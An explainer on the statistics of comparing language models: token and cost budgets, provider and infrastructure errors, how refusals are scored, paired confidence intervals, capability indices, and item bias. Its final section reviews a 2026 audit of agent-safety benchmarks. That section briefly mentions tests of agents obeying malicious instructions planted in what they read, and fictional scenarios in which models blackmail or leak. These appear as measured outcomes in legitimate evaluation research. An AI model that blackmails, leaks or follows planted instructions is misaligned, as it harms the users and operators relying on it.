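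The curves cross at a different point if the budget is in dollars. Suppose A's tokens cost $1 per million and B's cost $4. If both trends continue, the curves cross at about $160 per task, which buys 160 million tokens from A or 40 million from B, and both models solve 62% of tasks. A buyer with $100 per task should choose A, even though B is 10 points ahead when both use 100 million tokens.

A buyer may not want the highest-scoring model if the last few points cost too much. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) puts a price on each mistake and adds it to the cost of running the model. On difficult mathematics problems, the reasoning models of the time were the better choice when a mistake cost more than $0.20, ignoring waiting time.

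### Errors in the service that runs the model

A model can also lose points because of the company that hosts it. Several companies may sell access to the same open-weight model, and Epoch AI tested whether the choice of provider matters. It ran models including gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA Diamond through different providers, with four runs each. Every model's score depended on the provider, though some varied more than others. These are the main causes Epoch AI found, with signs an evaluator can look for:

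| Cause | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The provider rejected requests because of rate limits | Error codes in place of responses |
| Answers came back empty or cut off | No final answer, although the token count is below the limit |
| The provider's output limit was lower than advertised, or too low for the model | Many answers ending at the same length |
| The effort setting never reached the model | The same score and token use at every effort level |
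| A response took more than ten minutes | Timeouts, especially on hard questions |
| The model repeated a passage until it hit the limit | Very long answers with repeated text |

The reasoning-effort setting was ignored when gpt-oss ran on Amazon Bedrock, because Bedrock did not correctly receive it from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. An evaluator who looked only at the scores might have concluded that gpt-oss doesn't benefit from more reasoning.

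Providers also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. A model tested in its first week, when most people want a result, may therefore score too low.

The interface also affects scores. Developers report gains from using their own interfaces, up to 3% for OpenAI on SWE-bench Verified and 23 points for MiniMax on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Epoch AI relays these figures but has not tested them. An evaluator can check for a difference with little effort by running 50 practice tasks through both the developer's interface and the one planned for the test. An evaluator who doesn't want to send private tasks to the developer should at least try to reproduce a published score on a public benchmark.

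Even when every request succeeds, different serving software can run the same open-weight model slightly differently. Zhu and colleagues point out that these differences matter more for agents than for single questions, because one different tool call can change all the steps that follow.

### Memory and processor limits

Agents run their commands on a computer that the evaluator provides, and its memory and processing power can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that began when as many as 6% of tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were failing because of infrastructure errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of each resource for every task. Anthropic's system treated that amount as a maximum and stopped any task that exceeded it, even for a moment.

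Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness with six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit at all. It gives these results for three of them:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate from the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit (1×) | 5.8% | – |
| Up to 3× the recommended amount | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

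Up to 3×, the extra room mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the model would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so preventing crashes can't explain the whole gain. The extra room also let the model use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing several large software libraries and run out of memory under a strict limit, while others write the mathematics themselves and need very little. A strict limit therefore favours some models over others, even if it is the same for all of them.

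The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran each of 227 problems ten times, and five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The effect had the same direction for several Claude models, but Anthropic hasn't tested other developers' models rigorously. It also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it hasn't measured this.

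Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher maximum, set so that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a maximum of three times the guaranteed amount met that condition. Anthropic also advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

### Refusals and failed calls

Moon puts every request into one of five categories: correct, wrong, no answer because the model hit its output limit, no answer for another reason, and provider failure. This keeps a rate-limit error from being counted as a wrong answer, but refusals also need their own category.

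Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks. It solves 120, gets 50 wrong, runs out of budget on 8 and refuses 10, and the provider fails on the other 12. Its score is 60% if we count all 200 tasks, 63.8% if we exclude the provider failures, and 67.4% if we also exclude the refusals.

The evaluator should rerun the 12 provider failures. Dropping them is riskier because timeouts are more common on long, hard tasks, so the remaining tasks would be easier on average. The evaluator should decide whether to rerun a task based on the error code, never the score, and apply the same rule to every model. Otherwise one model may get extra attempts. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) similarly recovers from infrastructure failures separately but keeps runs that exhausted their budget in the total. In its provider test, which was meant to measure reliability, Epoch AI counted requests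 that still failed after three retries as wrong, but it normally clears such errors before publishing a model's score.

How to count refusals depends on the claim being tested. They count as failures in a claim about how useful the model is to an ordinary customer. If the claim is about what the model can do, a refusal provides no evidence about ability, so counting refusals as failures gives only a lower bound on the score. Leaving them out assumes that the refused tasks were no harder than the rest. OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many samples refusals affected, which lets readers calculate the score either way.

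### Paired comparison and repeated runs

With these errors removed, a gap between two models may still be due to chance. Suppose Models A and B each attempt the same 200 tasks once:

| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 96 | 24 |
| A fails | 12 | 68 |

Model A solves 120 tasks (60%) and Model B solves 108 (54%), a difference of 6 points. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

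√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 200) = 0.049, or 4.9 points

This ignores the fact that both models took the same tasks. A paired comparison gives each task +1 if only A solves it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The average is (24 − 12) / 200 = 0.06, the same 6 points, but the standard error is smaller:

√((24 + 12) / 200 − 0.06²) / √200 = 0.030, or 3.0 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.7 to 15.7 points in an unpaired analysis and from 0.2 to 11.8 points in a paired one. Miller suggests publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores, since readers can't work these out from two percentages.

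The paired result is still borderline. If A and B were equally likely to win each of the 36 tasks on which they differed, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 12 would happen about 6.5% of the time. The evaluator would need about 385 tasks like these to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points.

Small changes in score can easily mislead. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, the model failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. The same calculation gives this drop of 3.4 percentage points a standard error of 4.0. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per effort level, and they caution that such reversals may be random.

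Repeating every task several times reduces the random variation in each model's answers, but it doesn't add new tasks. Moon ran Claude Sonnet 5 five times on each of 30 problems, and it answered correctly in 137 of 150 attempts (91.3%). Treating these as 150 separate problems would give an interval of about 87% to 96%. Moon resampled whole problems, together with all their attempts, and got a wider interval of 81% to 99%. The simplest correct method is to average each model's attempts on a task before taking the paired difference. Mistakes like treating repeated attempts as separate problems seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found standard errors in typical evaluations were 40% to 60% too small.

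Comparing many models creates more chances for a false result. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still appear to differ at the usual 5% threshold. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends correcting for the number of comparisons as well as pairing. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of pairs, which here gives about 0.1%.

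If money is limited, extra runs are most useful where results are uncertain. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise enough. Stopping based on precision is different from adding runs until one model appears to win, which will eventually produce a false winner.

### Before believing a small gap

1. Check that both models had the same kind of budget, and compare their actual tokens, cost and time per task.
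2. Confirm from token use that each effort setting took effect.
3. Look at the score at half the budget and at the full budget. If the gap is changing, report the curve.
4. Count the rate-limit errors, timeouts, empty answers and cut-off answers for each model, and rerun the provider failures by one rule.
5. Recalculate the gap with refusals left out. If the order changes, publish both versions.
6. Run some practice tasks through each developer's own interface and compare the scores.
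7. For agent tasks, match the memory, processor and time limits, and run the models at the same times of day.
8. Run one model twice and treat the two runs as if they came from different models. If the gap between them is as large as the one between A and B, more runs are necessary.
9. Calculate the paired standard error, counting tasks and not attempts, and correct for the number of models compared.
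10. If the gap is below 3 points on an agent benchmark and any of these checks is missing, call it a tie.

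## Placing models on one scale of general capability

A reliable gap on one benchmark shows only which model does better on that benchmark, but readers often want to know which is stronger overall. The two models may not even have taken the same tests, because evaluators move to harder benchmarks once new models score close to 100%, and older models would score close to zero on the harder ones. Evaluators who study a particular trait, such as honesty, also need to know how much of a result comes from the model's general capability.

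For all of these purposes, researchers calculate a capability score, a single number per model that estimates its general capability from many benchmarks.

### How closely benchmarks agree

A single score for general capability makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation for every pair among 17 benchmarks (15 according to its more detailed notes) and found a median of 0.73. The median was nearly as high for pairs in different categories (0.68) as for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests (0.79).

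Some of these correlations may be calculated from as few as five models. They also depend on which models are in the pool, because a model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any test. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of its general capability and a skill specific to that benchmark, with each specific skill having a variance of 1. If general capability has a variance of 9 in a pool of old and new models, the correlation between two benchmarks is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Among this year's frontier models, general capability might have a variance of only 1, which would give a correlation of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. A capability score is therefore likely to separate generations of models better than it ranks current frontier models.

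### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used it to check whether safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. They calculated capability scores in four steps:

1. They put the scores on 12 capability benchmarks into a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
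2. In each column, they subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.
3. They found the weights, with squares adding up to 1, that made the weighted sums vary as much as possible between models. This set of weights is the first principal component.
4. They used each model's weighted sum as its capability score.

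For example, the weights on three benchmarks might be 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. A model that is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on the first benchmark, 0.9 above on the second and 0.3 below on the third would score 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.5.

The first component captured 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models. These figures follow almost directly from the correlations between benchmarks. If every pair of b benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is:

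share = (1 + (b − 1) × r) / b

Ren and colleagues' benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 among the chat models. With 12 benchmarks, the formula gives 70.2%, very close to the share they found. A share of 70% therefore reflects the agreement between the benchmarks and is not separate evidence for a general ability.

Later studies found similar shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found a share of 79.4% in a snapshot of frontier models, so the pattern is probably not just an effect of mixing old models with new ones. That study also used parallel analysis, which compares the components with those from random tables of the same size. With each benchmark's variance set to 1, the first component had a variance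 of 9.53, while random data would rarely have produced more than 1.79. No other component was larger than chance would explain.

The choice of benchmarks can change the result. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the first component explains 90% of the variance, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. The five include HumanEval, a coding benchmark, but not MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The correlation between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro was only 0.04.

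### Joining benchmarks that few models share

PCA needs a score in every cell of the table, and real tables have large gaps. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the cells. They adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is:

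score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 155 should score σ(0.1 × 10) = σ(1), or 73%.

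In practice, only the scores are known. Software adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Models that have taken several benchmarks connect the rest, as in this invented table:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 27% | not tested |
| Model B | 73% | 40% |
| Model C | not tested | 60% |

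For simplicity, suppose that both slopes are 0.1 and Benchmark 1 has a difficulty of 145. Model A's capability is then 135 and Model B's is 155. Model B scores only 40% on Benchmark 2, so that benchmark's difficulty must be about 4 points above Model B's capability, or 159. Model C scores 60% on Benchmark 2, so its capability is about 4 points above that difficulty, or 163. The formula predicts that Model C would score 86% on Benchmark 1, which it never took.

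The scores alone don't determine where zero falls on the scale or how large a unit is. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix both by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its slope to 1.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian calculation that gives a range of plausible values for each model, whereas the 2025 paper found a single best fit. The published score is the average of that range, with a 90% interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because their scores are fixed, and every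 other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

Benchmarks of equal difficulty can give very different amounts of information. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

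ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty more sharply, but over a narrower range of capability. On any benchmark, scores near 0% or 100% give little information about capability. With a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to a gain of 0.4 capability points, while going from 98% to 99% corresponds to a gain of 7 points. A small error in a very high score could therefore change a model's estimated capability a lot. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

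An ECI value is meaningful only in comparison with other values, and it can shift when Epoch AI adds results for other models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals. The objection seems right, because assuming a differently shaped curve could stretch one part of the scale and shrink another. Two models that are far apart would stay in the same order, but a claim that progress has doubled in speed might no longer hold.

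### What one number misses

Ho and colleagues compared their formula's predictions with the scores used to fit it. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² (the share of the variation that the predictions explain) was 0.81. In a harder test, they used the capability scores to predict METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that models can complete. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and predicted the rest with an R² of 0.85. Predicting from GPQA Diamond scores alone gave an R² of 0.75, and the median for single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

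Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than their capability scores predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

The same contrast appears in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a PCA of benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The next component separated models with equal general capability. These were its largest weights:

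| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer's graphical interface | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer's graphical interface | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Playing a factory-building game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Visual understanding of physics | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

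The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore named it "Claudiness". Models with high scores are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics than expected from their general capability.

Claudiness is a tentative result. It was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and many of the scores behind it are estimates. Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which may have made existing patterns look stronger. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so current Claude models may have a different profile. Ho and colleagues' prediction errors also suggest the pattern without using any estimated scores, although they come from largely the same data.

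Other researchers have found more dimensions. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the main factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and up to three components were larger than expected by chance. The paper therefore uses three dimensions to predict scores, although some of its tests worked better with two or more than three. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) divides broad abilities such as language understanding into several narrower skills. The right number of dimensions seems to depend on the models, the benchmarks and the use.

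Differences also appear within a single benchmark. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares two 70-billion-parameter models on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. Their totals differed by 7 correct answers out of 5,761, but one model was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. Which of two smaller models did better depended on whether the correct option was A or C, which suggests that some of these differences come from the answer format.

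### What the main factor represents

Even a dominant factor may not be a single ability. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, coding, mathematics and other skills are unrelated, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

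Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues instead that the dominant factor in open-model scores is mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters. In his statistical model, a language model's size can influence several separate capabilities, which then influence its scores, with an allowance for measurement error. On a large set of BBH results, this fitted better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit better than a method based on scaling laws.

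Kearns's results are a good reason not to treat the main factor as something like human intelligence. They matter less to someone who only wants to know which of two models is stronger, because a model that does better at most things is stronger even if its size explains why. Outsiders also can't apply the method to most frontier models, because developers don't publish the models' sizes.

### Items that favour one model family

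A capability score rests on the assumption that a benchmark is equally difficult for every model. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) questions this assumption because developers fine-tune their models to different degrees on different data. A model fine-tuned on legal questions will score higher on a test that includes law without becoming more capable in general.

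Researchers can test the assumption one item (a question or task) at a time. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if models from one group are more likely to get it right than equally capable models from another group. Suppose that, among equally capable models, 70% of Family A and 40% of Family B answer an item correctly. The odds of a correct answer are 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33 for Family A and 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 for Family B. The odds ratio is 2.33 / 0.67 = 3.5, where a value of 1 would mean no difference.

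Matching the models on ability is essential, as another invented item shows:

| | Family A, correct | Family B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 1 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
| Stronger models | 12 of 15 | 4 of 5 |
| All models | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

Over all the models, the odds ratio is (13 × 13) / (7 × 7), or about 3.4, which looks like a strong advantage for Family A. But the weaker models in both families are right 20% of the time, and the stronger ones 80%. Family A does better only because it has more strong models. The Mantel-Haenszel method avoids this mistake by comparing models within each ability band and then combining the bands:

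odds ratio = Σ(A right × B wrong / n) / Σ(A wrong × B right / n)

Here n is the number of models in the band. For this item, the numerator is 1 × 12 / 20 + 12 × 1 / 20 = 1.2 and the denominator is 4 × 3 / 20 + 3 × 4 / 20 = 1.2, so the odds ratio is 1 and there is no DIF.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied this method to 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. They matched the models on their overall tendency to refuse. Because they tested 398 items, they replaced the usual 5% threshold with a much stricter one based on simulated data without DIF. They still found 13 items on which the two developers' models differed.

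HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests inside a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately on each of these, only one flagged item remained. Most of the apparent DIF may therefore have come from averaging different behaviours into one score. The narrower matching could also have hidden real differences between the developers, because it estimates a model's tendency to refuse from the same items it then tests. The eleven models were split into three ability bands of about four each, so the method could have found only large differences.

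Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, had far more models, from five open-weight families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. For each of five benchmarks, they kept the half of the items with the least DIF and ranked the models again, choosing the items without using results from the models they were ranking or from others with the same owner. The overall rankings hardly changed, but many pairs of models from different families that had been within one point of each other swapped places. For comparison, Zheng and Yang also chose halves at random, with the same mix of subjects and difficulty:

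| Benchmark | Close pairs reversed, low-DIF half | Close pairs reversed, random half |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the benchmarks, removing the high-DIF items reversed the order of many more closely scored pairs of models than removing items at random. Some of these reversals are unrelated to model family, because close pairs within a family also swapped more often than chance would explain, though by a smaller margin. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks. DIF therefore seems to be a serious problem when ranking models less than one point apart, but not for the broad order of models.

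Very few researchers have compared families of language models in this way. The closest earlier work that Zheng and Yang cite is a course report on Llama and Qwen. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) also tested for DIF, but between translations of a benchmark. Neither Stewart and colleagues nor Zheng and Yang compared the leading developers' models on a test of capability. The check requires each model's result on every item and a reasonable number of models per family, but many benchmarks publish only total scores.

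### Harness effects inside the scale

DIF analysis can't detect a problem that affects every item equally. If a harness lowers one family's scores equally on every item, the analysis estimates a lower ability for that family, and each item then looks fair.

Using capability scores to compare models is therefore circular. An evaluator may want a capability score to judge whether a surprising result comes from the model or from the test setup, but the score is itself an average of results from particular setups. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that in their external data, different models were generally not tested with the same harness on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's own runs are more consistent, but a shared harness can still suit one model better than another.

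Suppose a model should score 60% on four benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1, but the harness reduces every score to 50%. Its estimated capability falls by about 4 points. All four scores fit the lower estimate, so the data don't reveal the error. If the harness affected only one of the four, the estimate would fall by roughly 1 point, and that benchmark's score would be noticeably lower than the estimate predicts.

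One model's harness problem can also change another model's estimated capability. In the earlier table, Model B's 40% on Benchmark 2 connects the two benchmarks. If Model B would have scored 50% in a better harness, the difficulty of Benchmark 2 should have been 155 instead of 159, and Model C's capability 159 instead of 163. Such errors partly cancel out across hundreds of scores, but new and very difficult benchmarks often have few scores.

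Harnesses could also explain part of Claudiness, since its largest positive weights are on agent tasks, where the harness matters most. Epoch AI plausibly attributes the pattern to Anthropic's priorities, but benchmark totals can't distinguish a model that is good at agent tasks from one that suits the harnesses used to test them.

Adding benchmarks doesn't solve the problem if they use the same harnesses. Ho and colleagues suggest choosing benchmarks carefully or giving more weight to the reliable ones. An evaluator can also calculate the scale twice, with results from a different harness each time. If two models swap ranks, the scale can't show which is stronger. The evaluator should also leave out the benchmark under study, because otherwise that benchmark's errors become part of the capability score used to interpret its results.

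## Separating a specific trait from general capability

Evaluators often want to compare models on one trait, such as honesty or resistance to manipulation. But a model may do better on a test of that trait only because it is more capable in general. For example, if an honesty test counts false statements, a model with broader knowledge will make fewer of them, even if it is just as prone to deceive.

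A weak model can also look safe. AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks with several steps, counts a failed attempt as safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, and the safest on AgentHarm was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest. It may have refused the tasks or tried and failed.

### Correlating the trait with capability

The simplest check is whether stronger models score higher on the trait. In 2024, Ren and colleagues did this for many safety benchmarks, using chat models of the time. They oriented every safety score so that higher meant safer, then calculated each one's rank correlation with a capability score built from 12 other benchmarks. They were concerned about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

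The correlation with general capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgment, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Both are higher than the average correlation between the capability benchmarks. For sycophancy, the correlation was −0.67, so stronger models tended to agree with users' mistakes more often. Ren and colleagues label that correlation low, presumably because a developer can't improve the score just by making the model stronger. But when someone compares a weak model with a strong one, a correlation of −0.67 makes it as hard to separate sycophancy from general capability as +0.67 would.

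Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation with general capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero.

In R-Judge, a more realistic example, a model reads 571 records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, Wang and colleagues found that the share of safe records labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. But a model that labels every record safe would get a perfect score on this measure, so the low correlation doesn't show that it measures safety separately from general knowledge.

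R-Judge's official metric, F1, is flawed in a different way, because a model that always outputs "unsafe" would score higher than five of the 21 real models tested. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always outputs "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69. F1 also had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, so whether R-Judge appears to measure capability depends on the metric.

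Measures of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, can also reflect general capability. Suppose Model A is 90% confident on every question and gets 90% right, while Model B is 60% confident and gets 60% right. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for Model A and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for Model B. Lower is better, so Model A scores better only because it is more accurate. RMS calibration error, which compares each level of confidence with the accuracy at that level, is zero for both. Ren and colleagues found a correlation with accuracy of 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for RMS calibration error. They recommend using metrics that control for capability, because researchers tend to forget advice about how to interpret a benchmark.

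### Removing what capability predicts

Suppose two tests of honesty rank models in much the same order. They may both measure honesty, or they may both measure capability. A partial correlation estimates how closely the tests agree once the part that capability explains is removed from both. For tests x and y and a capability score c, it is:

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xc × r_yc) / √((1 − r_xc²) × (1 − r_yc²))

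If the tests have a correlation of 0.60 with each other, and 0.70 and 0.80 with capability, this gives:

(0.60 − 0.70 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.49) × (1 − 0.64)) = 0.04 / 0.43 = 0.09

Almost all the agreement between the tests was due to capability.

The same calculation can be done with residuals. The evaluator fits a line that predicts each test score from capability, subtracts the prediction from the actual score, and correlates what is left. (Wang and colleagues do this with ranks, so that a few extreme scores don't dominate.)

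Residuals can also describe a single model. Suppose the line is: honesty = 0.8 × capability − 50.

| | Capability | Predicted honesty | Actual honesty | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 150 | 70 | 74 | +4 |
| Model B | 140 | 62 | 70 | +8 |

Model B scores further above what its capability predicts, but Model A is still more honest on this test. A researcher studying training methods might care about the residuals, but the actual scores are more useful to a user who wants honest answers.

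These methods assume that the relationship is roughly linear, and that the capability score is accurate and covers the abilities that matter for the test. The score's accuracy is very important.

### What a noisy capability score does

The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between models, with the rest being noise. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.7, noise multiplies its correlations with other tests by √0.7, or 0.84. In the example, the true correlations of 0.70 and 0.80 would then appear in the data as 0.59 and 0.67. The two tests would still have a correlation of 0.60 with each other, so the partial correlation becomes:

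(0.60 − 0.59 × 0.67) / √((1 − 0.34) × (1 − 0.45)) = 0.35

Noise in the capability scores makes the residuals from the two tests agree, and an evaluator could easily mistake this agreement for a shared trait. The noise flattens the fitted line on each test. With a reliability of 0.7, a true slope of 0.8 shrinks to 0.56, so a model whose true capability is 20 points above average will tend to score 4.8 points above the line. Strong models therefore end up above the line on both tests, and weak ones below it.

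A reliability of 0.7 is realistic for a capability score based on one benchmark. Noise here includes any skill that is specific to that benchmark, and typical capability benchmarks have a correlation of about 0.7 with each other. Averaging k such benchmarks raises the reliability to 0.7k / (1 + 0.7(k − 1)), if general capability is all they have in common. In the example, this gives:

| Benchmarks in the capability score | Reliability | Partial correlation |
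|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| No noise | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Adjusting for MMLU alone would therefore leave a good deal of capability in the result. An evaluator can correct for noise by dividing each observed correlation with capability by the square root of the reliability, but a wrong estimate of the reliability can produce an impossible value. If the observed correlations were 0.70 and 0.80 and the evaluator assumed a reliability of 0.7, the corrected partial correlation would be −1.25, below the minimum of −1. It is safer to try several plausible reliabilities and report how much the result changes.

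### The 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues audited four agent-safety benchmarks to find out whether a developer choosing a model could use one benchmark's score in place of another's. The four were AgentHarm, R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The last two test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. The researchers applied partial correlation to the three benchmarks that most models completed.

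The study started with 22 models from nine developers, released in 2024 and 2025, but not every model could take every test. InjecAgent produced usable results for all 22 models, R-Judge for 21, AgentHarm for 19 and AgentDojo for only 5. Eighteen models had results on InjecAgent, R-Judge and AgentHarm, and these three tests ranked them quite differently. For example, Llama 3.1 8B was the safest model on AgentHarm but classified only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe.

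The capability score was the average of each model's standardised results on MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Wang and colleagues then checked whether the safety scores predicted behaviour on three other tests: success at retail customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and refusing harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks. The top row of this table gives plain correlations, and the others are adjusted for capability:

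| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, safe records recognised | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

The +0.72 correlation between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks is the only adjusted correlation clearly distinguishable from chance. When Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers, its 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation is good evidence that AgentHarm measures something besides knowledge. But AgentHarm scores predict little about blackmail, so the correlation isn't evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general.

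Even this result is sensitive to missing data. Three models had no valid AgentHarm score. Two of them had every other score this comparison needed, and if both had been very safe on AgentHarm, the interval would have run from −0.22 to 0.90.

InjecAgent has a more widespread problem, because weaker models often produce output its software can't score. The share of valid output ranged from 39% to 100% across models and correlated with capability (r = 0.55). Llama 3.1 8B's score could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, depending on whether invalid output counts as a failure or a success. No statistical adjustment for capability can recover what the model would have done if its output had been valid.

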